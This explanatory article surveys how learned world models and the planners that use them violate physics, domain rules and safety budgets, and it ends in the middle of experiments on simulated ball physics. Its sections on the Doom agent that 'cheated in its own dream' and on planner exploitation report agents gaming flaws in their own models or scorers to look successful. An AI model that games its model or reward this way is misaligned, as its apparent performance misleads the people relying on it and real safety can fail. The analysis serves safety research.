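# Rule violations in learned world models: how predictive agents break physical laws, domain rules and safety constraints

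## What a learned world model is and how it can break a rule

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action that an agent might take. A warehouse robot can use one to estimate what happens to a stack of boxes if it pulls out the bottom one, and a self-driving car can use one to compare braking with swerving before it does either. Engineers also build simulators by hand from equations and explicit rules, but a world model learns its dynamics from training data, so nothing guarantees that objects in its predictions stay solid, that chess pieces move legally or that a collision counts as bad.

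In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber brought it into modern deep learning in 2018, when they showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. The term has since broadened. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, it often means just a function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. Elsewhere, researchers apply it to general-purpose simulators, including large video generators, but disagree about whether those count as world models.

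### The definition

An agent rarely observes everything that matters. A car's cameras don't show the child behind the parked van. So the model first compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state $z_t$, and then predicts from that state and a candidate action $a_t$:

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ a safety cost, a numerical penalty for each unsafe event. The model outputs a probability distribution because the child may or may not run out. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into the model with the next action produces a rollout, a sequence of imagined future states in which small errors can compound.

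This version, with the cost term, comes from *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 163 works whose formula also includes event flags, such as the end of an episode. Zidan and colleagues write nearly the same formula without $c_t$. A model with no cost output can predict a crash accurately, but another component has to identify the crash as bad. A model's internal state can also miss differences that matter for safety because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action. For example, if nobody in the training data ever ran out from behind a van, a street with a child behind a van and a street without one earn the same reward, so training does little to make the model distinguish them.

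The phrase "given an action" can mean two things. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes what tended to follow when somebody took an action, written $p(Y \mid H, A)$, from what would follow if the agent were made to take it, written $P(Y \mid H, \mathrm{do}(A))$. Planning needs the causal quantity, but fitting a model to logs gives the observational one. Suppose human drivers accelerate towards a crossing mostly when the pedestrian has waved them on, and the recording misses the wave. A predictor fitted to those logs will associate acceleration with a safe outcome. To treat its predictions as causal, developers need data that cover the action in question and an argument that no such hidden factor is present.

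### Forms

Many world models make predictions without producing images. PlaNet and the Dreamer family, both influential in reinforcement learning, compress camera images into a compact vector of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next vector. Rollouts therefore take little computation, but a person can't tell by looking at the vector whether a pedestrian is still in the predicted scene.

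*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that predicts only the reward, the move to play and the eventual value of a position. Its training does not require its hidden state to match the real state of the game. MuZero had no built-in rules for predicting positions, yet it matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that did, at Go, chess and shogi. In Go, it performed as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator, even when it searched for 10 seconds a move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. Extra search helped much less on Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there. A model can therefore support excellent play without representing a legal board, and a check for illegal states inside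 it would have no board to inspect.

Video models predict future images, which people can inspect for mistakes, though a realistic image can hide wrong physics or a wrong response to the action. Traffic models predict where road users will be, and occupancy models predict which parts of space will be full. OccWorld, for example, forecasts three-dimensional occupancy around a car. Such output is fairly easy to test for overlaps and clearances, but it depends on detecting and tracking objects, and rare or hidden objects can be missing from it. Some systems combine several forms of prediction, and some predict the future and the action together with shared parameters, so one flaw can corrupt both.

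### Uses

The most direct use of a learned world model is planning, in which a procedure called a planner compares rollouts of candidate actions and picks one. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the system encodes the current image and a goal, rolls a candidate action sequence forward through the latent model, scores only the final predicted state, and uses that score to revise the sequence. In a plain version of this scheme, knocking something over halfway doesn't lower the score of a plan that still reaches the goal, unless the designers add a penalty for what happens along the way.

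Learning in imagination means training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the model's rollouts instead of real experience. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. It substantially outperformed VPT, OpenAI's earlier offline agent, with a hundredth of the data. A policy trained this way may never query the world model after training, but it can retain biases it learned from the model.

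Developers also use world models to evaluate policies trained elsewhere. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran robot policies inside a video model and had a vision-language model judge the results. They found that the video model preserved the policies' relative rankings, although realistic object interaction remained hard to generate. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report a correlation of 0.989 between scores in their model and scores in the real world. These scores measure progress on tasks, and a model could rank policies correctly by progress while missing the occasions on which they hurt someone. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists the driving model GAIA-3 among the systems meant for this use. It adds that agreement depends on which policies developers test. A simulator tuned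 on familiar policies may misrank a controller that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

### Kinds of rule

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a usable simulator to respect the laws of its domain, stay coherent over many steps, and respond sensibly to a change of action. It notes that none of these properties implies the others. For example, a driving model can respond correctly to steering and still predict that the car will pass through a wall.

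Physical laws hold for everything, so a rollout in which objects pass through each other or gravity reverses is false, and a physics engine can often confirm the error. Domain rules come from people, such as the legal moves of chess, the commands a piece of software accepts, and traffic law. Safety constraints are limits designers put on their own agent, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians or a maximum gripping force. They can be stricter than the law or apply to things the law does not cover.

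An illegal move can't take place within a game of chess, so a model that predicts one is wrong. Drivers often run red lights, though, and a model that correctly predicts another driver doing so has broken no rule. A model that always predicted obedience would be dangerous, because it would send its own car into the junction while another driver was running the light. Chu and colleagues describe driving as a mixture of physical dynamics and social norms, and the norms concern what should happen as well as what will. The traffic rule binds the ego vehicle, the one whose actions the planner controls, while the model should predict the other cars' behavior accurately, whether or not it is legal.

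*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and other agents that act physically. It divides world-model failures into hallucination, where a model produces objects, spatial relations or actions that don't exist, and "rule violation", where failures of prediction lead agents to violate "physical laws, domain-specific rules, or safety constraints". The boundary between the two is unclear, because the survey places criteria for the physical conformity of generated scenes under hallucination, though physical conformity sounds like a matter of physical law. Its summary table also lists deliberate attacks, defences and a method for making models robust to changed conditions under rule violation, so the number of entries is not a count of spontaneous failures. Another review, *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI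 Agents* (2025), calls the faults it collects from driving and robotics models "pathologies".

### Safety as a budget

To make an agent respect a safety constraint, researchers usually state it as a constrained decision problem. In the notation of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which refers readers to a 1999 work by Altman for the theory, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

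$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ the expected cumulative cost and $d$ the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a collision now.

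The constraint holds only on average. If each collision has a cost of 1, costs are not discounted and $d$ is 0.01 per trip, a car that hits somebody once in a hundred trips satisfies the constraint. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that practitioners usually set the threshold above zero, which is incompatible with a rule that must hold in every state, and that finding a good threshold takes a lot of tuning. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets a stricter constraint, requiring expected future cost to stay below a threshold after every history that the agent could reach. A policy that drives carefully on nine streets and recklessly on a tenth can satisfy the ordinary constraint, but it violates the stricter one if the car could ever turn into the tenth street. Even the stricter constraint bounds an expectation, so it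 amounts to a ban only if the threshold is zero and costs can't be negative.

An agent that plans with a world model has another problem, because it computes only an estimate $\hat{J}_C$ of $J_C$ from rollouts. Keeping $\hat{J}_C \le d$ does not guarantee that $J_C \le d$. If the rollouts leave out the dangerous event, the planner will count no violations.

### One crossing, three failures

For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a crossing 25 metres away, where a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. The planner compares braking hard with keeping the car at constant speed. At constant speed, the car reaches the crossing in about 1.8 seconds and hits the pedestrian. A good model would predict the collision, the safety cost would penalise it, and the planner would brake.

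Now suppose that the pedestrian vanishes half a second into the rollout for keeping speed, which leaves the lane clear and the predicted cost at zero. This is an impossible prediction, a rollout that could not occur under the rules of the environment. Real models make this error. *PEDRA* (2025), a benchmark of pedestrian motion in generated video, lists people disappearing mid-path and people merging into each other among the most common failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) lists vanishing road users as one way that imagined futures avoid collisions that really happened. An observer can recognise the error without knowing how the real scene would have ended, because people do not vanish. Such an error is not always dangerous, since the best action may well be the same if the vanishing person was standing on the far pavement.

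In another rollout the pedestrian stays in view, notices the car and steps back onto the kerb. People do this, and every frame obeys physics. But this pedestrian is looking at a phone and would have kept walking. The model has produced a missed violation: a rollout that shows a permitted outcome for an action that would in fact break a rule. A physics check would pass it. To catch the error, a tester needs to know what really would have followed, or at least how often pedestrians in that position step back. (The vanishing pedestrian is a missed violation as well, because the rollout hides a collision. An impossible prediction and a missed violation can be the same rollout.)

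Finally, suppose the model predicts the scene correctly, including the collision, but the designers wrote a cost function that penalizes hitting vehicles and leaving the lane, not hitting pedestrians. The planner compares the two rollouts, finds no penalty in either, and keeps its speed because that is quicker. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing this case, where the specification omits the hazard, from the case where the specification includes the hazard but the model underestimates it. Better training data would help correct the model's underestimate but would not add the missing penalty.

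In all of these cases the car hits the person, so an accident record alone can't identify the fault. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the first component that went wrong, which requires logs of the internal state, the predicted alternatives and the executed action. An attacker who tampers with training data or sensor input can cause the same failures.

### Four levels of evidence

The survey sorts outcome evidence into four levels, according to how far along the path from prediction to consequence a test reaches.

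Model-level evidence compares predictions with what happened. A typical claim would be that forecasts of pedestrian positions are well calibrated over three seconds on city routes held out of training. Planning-level evidence shows whether the planner ranks candidate actions correctly and whether the violations it predicts match those that would occur. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) is an example. It inserts hazards such as a crossing pedestrian into recorded driving scenes and evaluates the new plan without executing it. When the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 was instructed to stop immediately, the share of collision-free plans rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, but the plans still collided in more than half of the samples. This result doesn't show whether the collisions came from bad forecasts or bad choices of action.

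Behaviour-level evidence comes from the actions an agent executes and includes collisions, near misses, broken rules and recoveries. For driving, it usually comes from closed-loop tests, where each action changes what the agent observes next. Operational evidence comes from sustained use and includes how quickly a monitor raises the alarm, how often a human or backup controller takes over, and whether an update makes the system worse.

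A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A forecaster with a small average error can still fail badly in the few moments before contact, which determine whether a plan is safe. A planner can also select an action because the model overestimates how well it will turn out, which is called planner exploitation, so accuracy on typical actions may not hold for the chosen one. Wang and colleagues propose counting an error as decision-critical only if it changes something such as the ranking of plans, the action selected or the predicted safety margin. Even a sound plan can fail in execution because the brakes respond late. If a car finishes a test without a collision, the result applies to that software version in those scenarios, and may no longer hold after a software update or when a sensor is dirty.

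A car can also have a clean safety record when its world model is wrong. A safety filter, which replaces proposed actions it classifies as unsafe, can prevent violations even while the model keeps predicting that occupied crossings are empty.

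## How prediction errors lead a planner to break rules

Small prediction errors can lead to broken rules in two ways. They can grow as the model makes new predictions from its earlier ones, and a planner that picks the rollout with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one whose outcome the model overestimates. The second problem arises even if the model's errors average out to zero.

### Growth along a rollout

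Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be, and each one-step prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ when it starts from the true position. After the first step it no longer starts there. It starts from its own last prediction, which is already off by $e_{k-1}$. How much this matters depends on the sensitivity $L$ of the dynamics, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant: two states a distance $e$ apart will be at most $Le$ apart one step later. The old error is multiplied by at most $L$, and the new step adds at most $\varepsilon$:

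$$e_k \le L\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon$$

Starting from $e_0 = 0$, this gives $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon(1 + L)$, then $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$, and so on. The geometric series sums to

$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

At $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but every term of the series equals 1, so the limit is simply $k\varepsilon$.

If each step adds 1 cm of error and $L = 1$, the total error after 50 steps (five seconds at ten predictions a second) is at most 0.5 m, which a one-metre safety margin would absorb. With $L = 1.1$ the error can reach about 11.6 m, and the bound passes one metre at step 26. With $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds 10 cm, however long the rollout. A ball settling into the bottom of a bowl has low sensitivity because it ends up in the same place wherever it started, while a stack of boxes about to topple has high sensitivity.

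Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for random dynamics. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. In their theorem, $L$ is the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real environment's, so designers can slow the error's growth by training a smoother model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes a trade-off. A very smooth model of the toppling boxes would get the toppling wrong, which raises $\varepsilon$. The bound is exact for deterministic linear models. In most other systems the error stays below it, because errors partly cancel and most states are less sensitive than the worst one.

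Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, train a model that takes the current state and a block of future actions and predicts all the resulting states in one call. No prediction becomes the input to another, so the recurrence above no longer applies. The model can still be wrong about the last state in the block, and the method doesn't limit the size of that error. Their tests, on 19 simulated humanoid tasks and a walking robot, measured the agent's performance but not its safety.

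### From wrong states to wrong costs

A safety budget limits cost, not metres. The standard result connecting model error to cost is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 for rewards and which works the same way for costs. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the total-variation error, the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability of any event at the next step, taken over all states and actions. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$ and the model has the cost of each state right, then for every policy

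$$|\hat{J}_C(\pi) - J_C(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count after discounting. It appears twice because the model can err at every one of those steps, and each error can affect all the cost that follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the total cost can't exceed 100, but an error of 0.001 per step allows the estimate to be off by up to 9.9. A predicted cost of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the true cost stays within a budget of 5.

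Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. When the costs of states are known, their bound becomes

$$c_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right]$$

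For the numbers above, the new bound gives 9.0 instead of 9.9, a small improvement. But at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the old bound allows an error of 198 on a scale that ends at 100, while the new one allows about 66.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. In a safety version of that case, a car is stuck in a forbidden zone and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 0.1% chance per step that it leaves for good. The true cost is 100 and the predicted cost is about 91. Most hazards are much less persistent. Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.001 at each step, costs 1 when it happens and changes nothing afterwards, and the model predicts that it never happens. The model's error per step is again 0.001, but the true cost is only about 0.1 and the predicted cost is 0, so the error in total cost is roughly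 a ninetieth of what the bound allows.

But the model has missed the entire hazard. With a budget of 0.05, the agent would incur twice the allowed cost while predicting a cost of zero. So the lemma overstates the likely error, but a small $\varepsilon$ still doesn't guarantee safety. The worst error over all states and actions also can't be measured from a finite log. The 2022 survey gives another version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This is easier to estimate, but the extra term grows when a planner looks for better actions than those in the logs.

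### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

A planner might choose among 100 plans that all have the same true cost. The model estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is the one with the most negative error. On average, that error is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the planner underestimates the cost of its chosen plan by that much. The average underestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000.

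For example, suppose every plan has an expected collision cost of 0.10, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the budget is 0.05. The plan with the lowest estimate will appear to have a cost of about 0.025. The planner will accept it as safe, although its expected cost is twice the budget. Each plan's estimate is unbiased, and the underestimate comes entirely from choosing the lowest one. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

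*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the effect as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for $N$ plans with error scale $\sigma$. At $N = 100$ this gives $3.0\sigma$, which is somewhat too high. The result assumes a list of plans fixed in advance. Many planners instead use the cross-entropy method, which draws new candidates around the best ones from the previous round, so the search can increasingly concentrate in a region that the model overrates. Real candidates also resemble each other, so their errors are less independent, which weakens the effect.

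An error that all plans share doesn't change which plan looks best. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore subtracts the average error across actions, which gives a tighter bound on the planner's regret, the gap between the chosen action and the best one. It then certifies a world model if no fixed action is estimated to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. This approach works for ranking plans, but not for checking them against a fixed risk budget. If the model underestimates every plan's collision risk by 0.05, it still ranks the plans perfectly, but the planner accepts plans whose true risk is over the budget.

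### The agent that cheated in its own dream

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the video game *Doom*, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a tiny controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model's predictions, which they called a dream.

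In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller visited states unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong. The controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which made the flaws easier to find.

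They addressed this by making the dream more random. The model produced a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely it sampled from that distribution. The table shows average scores after training at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
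| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent scored almost perfectly in its dream but did slightly worse in the real game than a policy that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the agent did not need a trick, because the model always sampled the most typical future, in which the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. At higher temperatures the monsters fired again, and tricks became less reliable because the same movement no longer produced the same response every time.

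Randomness helps only if the model gives the dangerous event some probability. Raising the temperature of a model trained without any fireballs would make its predictions noisier but would not produce fireballs. The best temperature was apparent only from scores in the real game, where a bad choice leads to nothing worse than a lost round. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that harder tasks would need repeated cycles in which the agent acts in the real environment and the model learns from the results. That would correct an exploited error, but only after the agent had acted on it.

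### How often planners exploit errors

Some planners fail for the opposite reason, because they haven't searched enough. Jia and colleagues separated the two cases by scoring a known working solution with the planner's scoring method. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the model scored the known solution better than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the planner would have chosen that solution if it had found it.

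On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. In one case the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The score was reliable when Jia and colleagues applied it to images of what really happened, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes, the AUROC was only 0.54. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging 30 similar demonstrations and executing the result solved 127, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

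A search four times larger brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where the failures came from too little search. So searching more after a plan fails, the usual response, may not help when the model's errors are large. The main type of failure also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models and changed nothing else, most failures became scoring failures. These are all failures to complete a task, but the same errors could also affect a safety cost computed from the same predictions.

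A planner can also exploit errors in the component that scores outcomes, even if the dynamics model is accurate. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied scorers learned from preference labels and found that harder search reduced the true return on every task but one. Ordinary validation did little to reveal the problem. One scorer was 88% accurate on held-out labels, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Testing a learned cost function on typical behaviour could miss the same problem.

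Optimism bias doesn't always come from the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample candidate plans. All of them overestimated their returns by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon and from 2.41 to 2.56 at the longest. The paper attributes the overestimate to how the value function was trained, and finds no evidence that its planner combining gradients and sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone did.

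*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is better in the real environment. It proves that, in any sufficiently rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in exactly their true order or rates them all the same. The geometric proof shows that unless the true value and the predicted value always improve in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, and it applies to expected costs as well as rewards.

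The theorem shows that making a model very accurate will not by itself remove every reversal. But the reversal may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find it. It also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

### When a wrong prediction does no harm

The theorem's main exception, a model that ranks policies correctly despite being wrong about the world, is the basis of the best argument that many violations are harmless. A driving model that lets a bird fly through a lamp post has broken a physical law, but this has no effect on whether the car should brake. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the argument precise. Planning methods repeatedly estimate how good a state is by looking one step ahead:

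$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the dynamics produce the next state $s'$, and $v$ assigns a value to each state. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both. The two models are then interchangeable for planning with those policies and functions, even if they treat the bird differently.

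The principle also gives a reason not to aim for accuracy everywhere. Grimm and colleagues prove that when a model has limited capacity, fitting it to predict all transitions as well as possible can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. A network that uses its capacity to predict moving leaves may have too little left to predict a pedestrian. They cite MuZero's success as support for the principle. But in Go or chess, the result of the game reflects everything that matters, and no single result does that for driving on a street.

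In a hypothetical driving simulation, a car's reward depends only on travel time, and the car drives on after a collision. Keeping speed at a certain crossing carries a 1% chance of hitting someone, but the car's model predicts no chance. The model and the simulation still give identical results for every value function that depends only on the time remaining, so the model is value equivalent to the simulation. A planner using the model reaches its destination exactly as fast as one with a perfect model, but its expected number of collisions at the crossing is 0.01, while the model predicts zero.

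Adding a function that equals 1 just after a collision and 0 otherwise fixes this. The two models then differ by $0.01\gamma$, so the flawed one no longer qualifies. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, until at most the true one is left. The argument that a model's errors are harmless therefore depends on which policies and functions were chosen, and it fails for any hazard they don't capture.

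A model fitted to data with no collisions may predict none, even if the hazard is listed. If the data do contain some collisions, predicting a collision probability of 0 where the true probability is 0.01 still adds only 0.0001 to a squared-error loss, so training that minimises average loss may do little to correct the error.

### Pessimistic penalties

One reply to exploitation is to make uncertain predictions look worse. Suppose designers have a number $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than the model's total-variation error for state $s$ and action $a$. The reasoning behind the simulation lemma then gives an upper limit on the true cost:

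$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat{J}_C(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over the model's own rollouts, so a planner can compute it. If the right-hand side is within budget, so is the true cost. The planner can then gain from a favourable error only where $u$ is too small.

MOPO, a method from 2020, applies this idea to reward. It learns only from a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, usually as estimated by an ensemble of models. Song and colleagues group it with MOReL, which sends the rollout into a terminal state when uncertainty is high, and COMBO, which makes the value estimates more conservative.

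If the uncertainty estimate $u$ is too low for a dangerous action, the planner tends to choose that action, exploiting errors in $u$ instead of errors in the model. Wang and colleagues report that COMBO found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. Even if $u$ is well calibrated on average, it can be too low for the actions the planner chooses, because the planner selects the predictions that look most attractive.

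The guarantee also severely restricts the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the multiplier in front of the sum is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step adds 9.9 to the estimated cost. Hardly any plan would stay within a cost limit of 5. Designers can use a smaller multiplier to let the agent act, but then the inequality no longer holds. A penalty on reward also does nothing about a hazard that the designers forgot to include. If the logs are full of cars speeding past a school, the model can predict speeding with little uncertainty, and the penalty will be close to zero.

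### Short rollouts

The other common remedy is to keep rollouts short, which limits how far errors can grow. MBPO, from 2019, starts many short rollouts from states the agent has visited, instead of a few long ones. With an error of 1 cm per step and $L = 1.1$, the total error is at most about 6 cm after five steps, compared with 11.6 m after 50. The method assumes that the visited states cover the situations that matter, and that the model stays accurate as the policy improves and starts to act differently. Another method, MACURA, drops the assumption that a model is equally accurate everywhere.

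Short rollouts also need something to account for what happens after they end. Song and colleagues write the usual solution as

$$\hat{G}_t^{(H)} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k R(z_{t+k},a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H},\pi(z_{t+H}))$$

The first part adds up the predicted rewards $R$ over $H$ steps, and $Q$ is a learned estimate of the reward after that. A hazard beyond step $H$ affects the plan only through $Q$, which can also be too high.

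In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 1.8 seconds from an occupied crossing. A five-step rollout at ten steps per second covers only half a second, so the first rollout contains no collision. If the planner replans as the car moves, a collision first appears in a rollout when the car is about 7 metres from the crossing, but the car needs about 12 metres to stop, even braking hard at 8 metres per second squared. The car would therefore hit the pedestrian even if every prediction were perfect, unless $Q$ reflected the danger earlier.

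The 2026 exploitability theory gives a formula for how far ahead a model of given accuracy can be trusted. If two models differ by a total-variation error of at most $\delta$, and designers tolerate reversals up to a size $\tau$, the longest effective horizon that is guaranteed safe is

$$H(\tau,\delta) = \frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\delta}}{2}$$

for rewards or costs between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a tolerance of 1, equivalent to one step at full cost, this is about 33 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100, and the tolerance would have to rise to about 9. The formula is tight, so nobody can guarantee a longer horizon from $\delta$ alone. It refers to how strongly the objective discounts the future, however, and not to the number of steps in a rollout. An agent can meet the condition by discounting more heavily, but then it gives less weight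 to distant accidents.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) challenges both replies. It uses long rollouts and replaces pessimism with a Bayesian approach, which weighs the models that could explain the data instead of assuming the worst of them. It includes a proof that this can work better in some problems. The difference could be large for safety. If one of twenty equally likely models predicts that an action will cause a collision and the others predict no collision, averaging gives the action a 5% risk, which a large enough reward can outweigh. A planner that prepares for the worst case would reject the action.

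## Experiments in simulated worlds with known physics

The bounds on planning error take the error per step as given, so they don't explain why a model breaks a physical law. Researchers study that question in small simulated worlds whose laws they wrote themselves. They train a model on simulated cases within a chosen range, such as balls moving at moderate speeds, and test it inside and outside that range. The simulator supplies the true outcome, so they can measure a violation instead of judging whether a video looks odd. They also know what was in the training data, so they can change one thing about it and see whether the violation goes away.

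Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, set out the design formally. A simulated world has a state $z_t$, such as the positions and velocities of some balls, a law $F$ that moves the state forward by a short time $\delta$, and a renderer $R$ that draws it:

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + \delta F(z_t), \qquad I_t = R(z_t)$$

The model receives only the images $I_t$. Its output obeys the law if some sequence of states that follows $F$ would produce the same images. In a world without friction, output that shows a ball slowing down with nothing touching it fails this test, even if the images are sharp.

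### Moving balls

Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models, which generate frames by gradually removing noise, on simulated videos of three motions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. The models had 22.5 million to 310 million parameters, and the training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then located the balls and computed the average error in their velocity.

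Within the training range, larger models and more data reduced the error. For constant motion, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest model with the most data. That left almost no room for improvement. The simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010 because the program's measurements were slightly off.

With speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos. A larger model with 456 million parameters did no better on constant motion, which follows from inertia, one of the simplest physical laws.

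Accuracy on unseen speeds depended heavily on where they lay relative to the training data. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls at speeds in between drifted towards the slow or the fast range. With a narrower gap, the model predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. In the collision task, it also handled combinations of speeds surrounded by training data, but made large errors beyond the outer edge of the data.

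Another experiment tested new combinations of familiar objects in a simulator called PHYRE. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers held back ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Model | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
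|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Largest | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Largest | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Medium | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of video. That seems right, but each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity rose together and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

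### Copying the nearest example

To find out how the models behaved outside their training range, Kang and colleagues trained one on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on slower balls. In the generated videos, the balls sped up towards the training range. The researchers then added mirror images of the training videos, which showed balls moving left. After this change, slow balls that started out moving right occasionally reversed direction. The law of inertia is the same in both directions, so adding the flipped videos should not have affected a model that had learned it.

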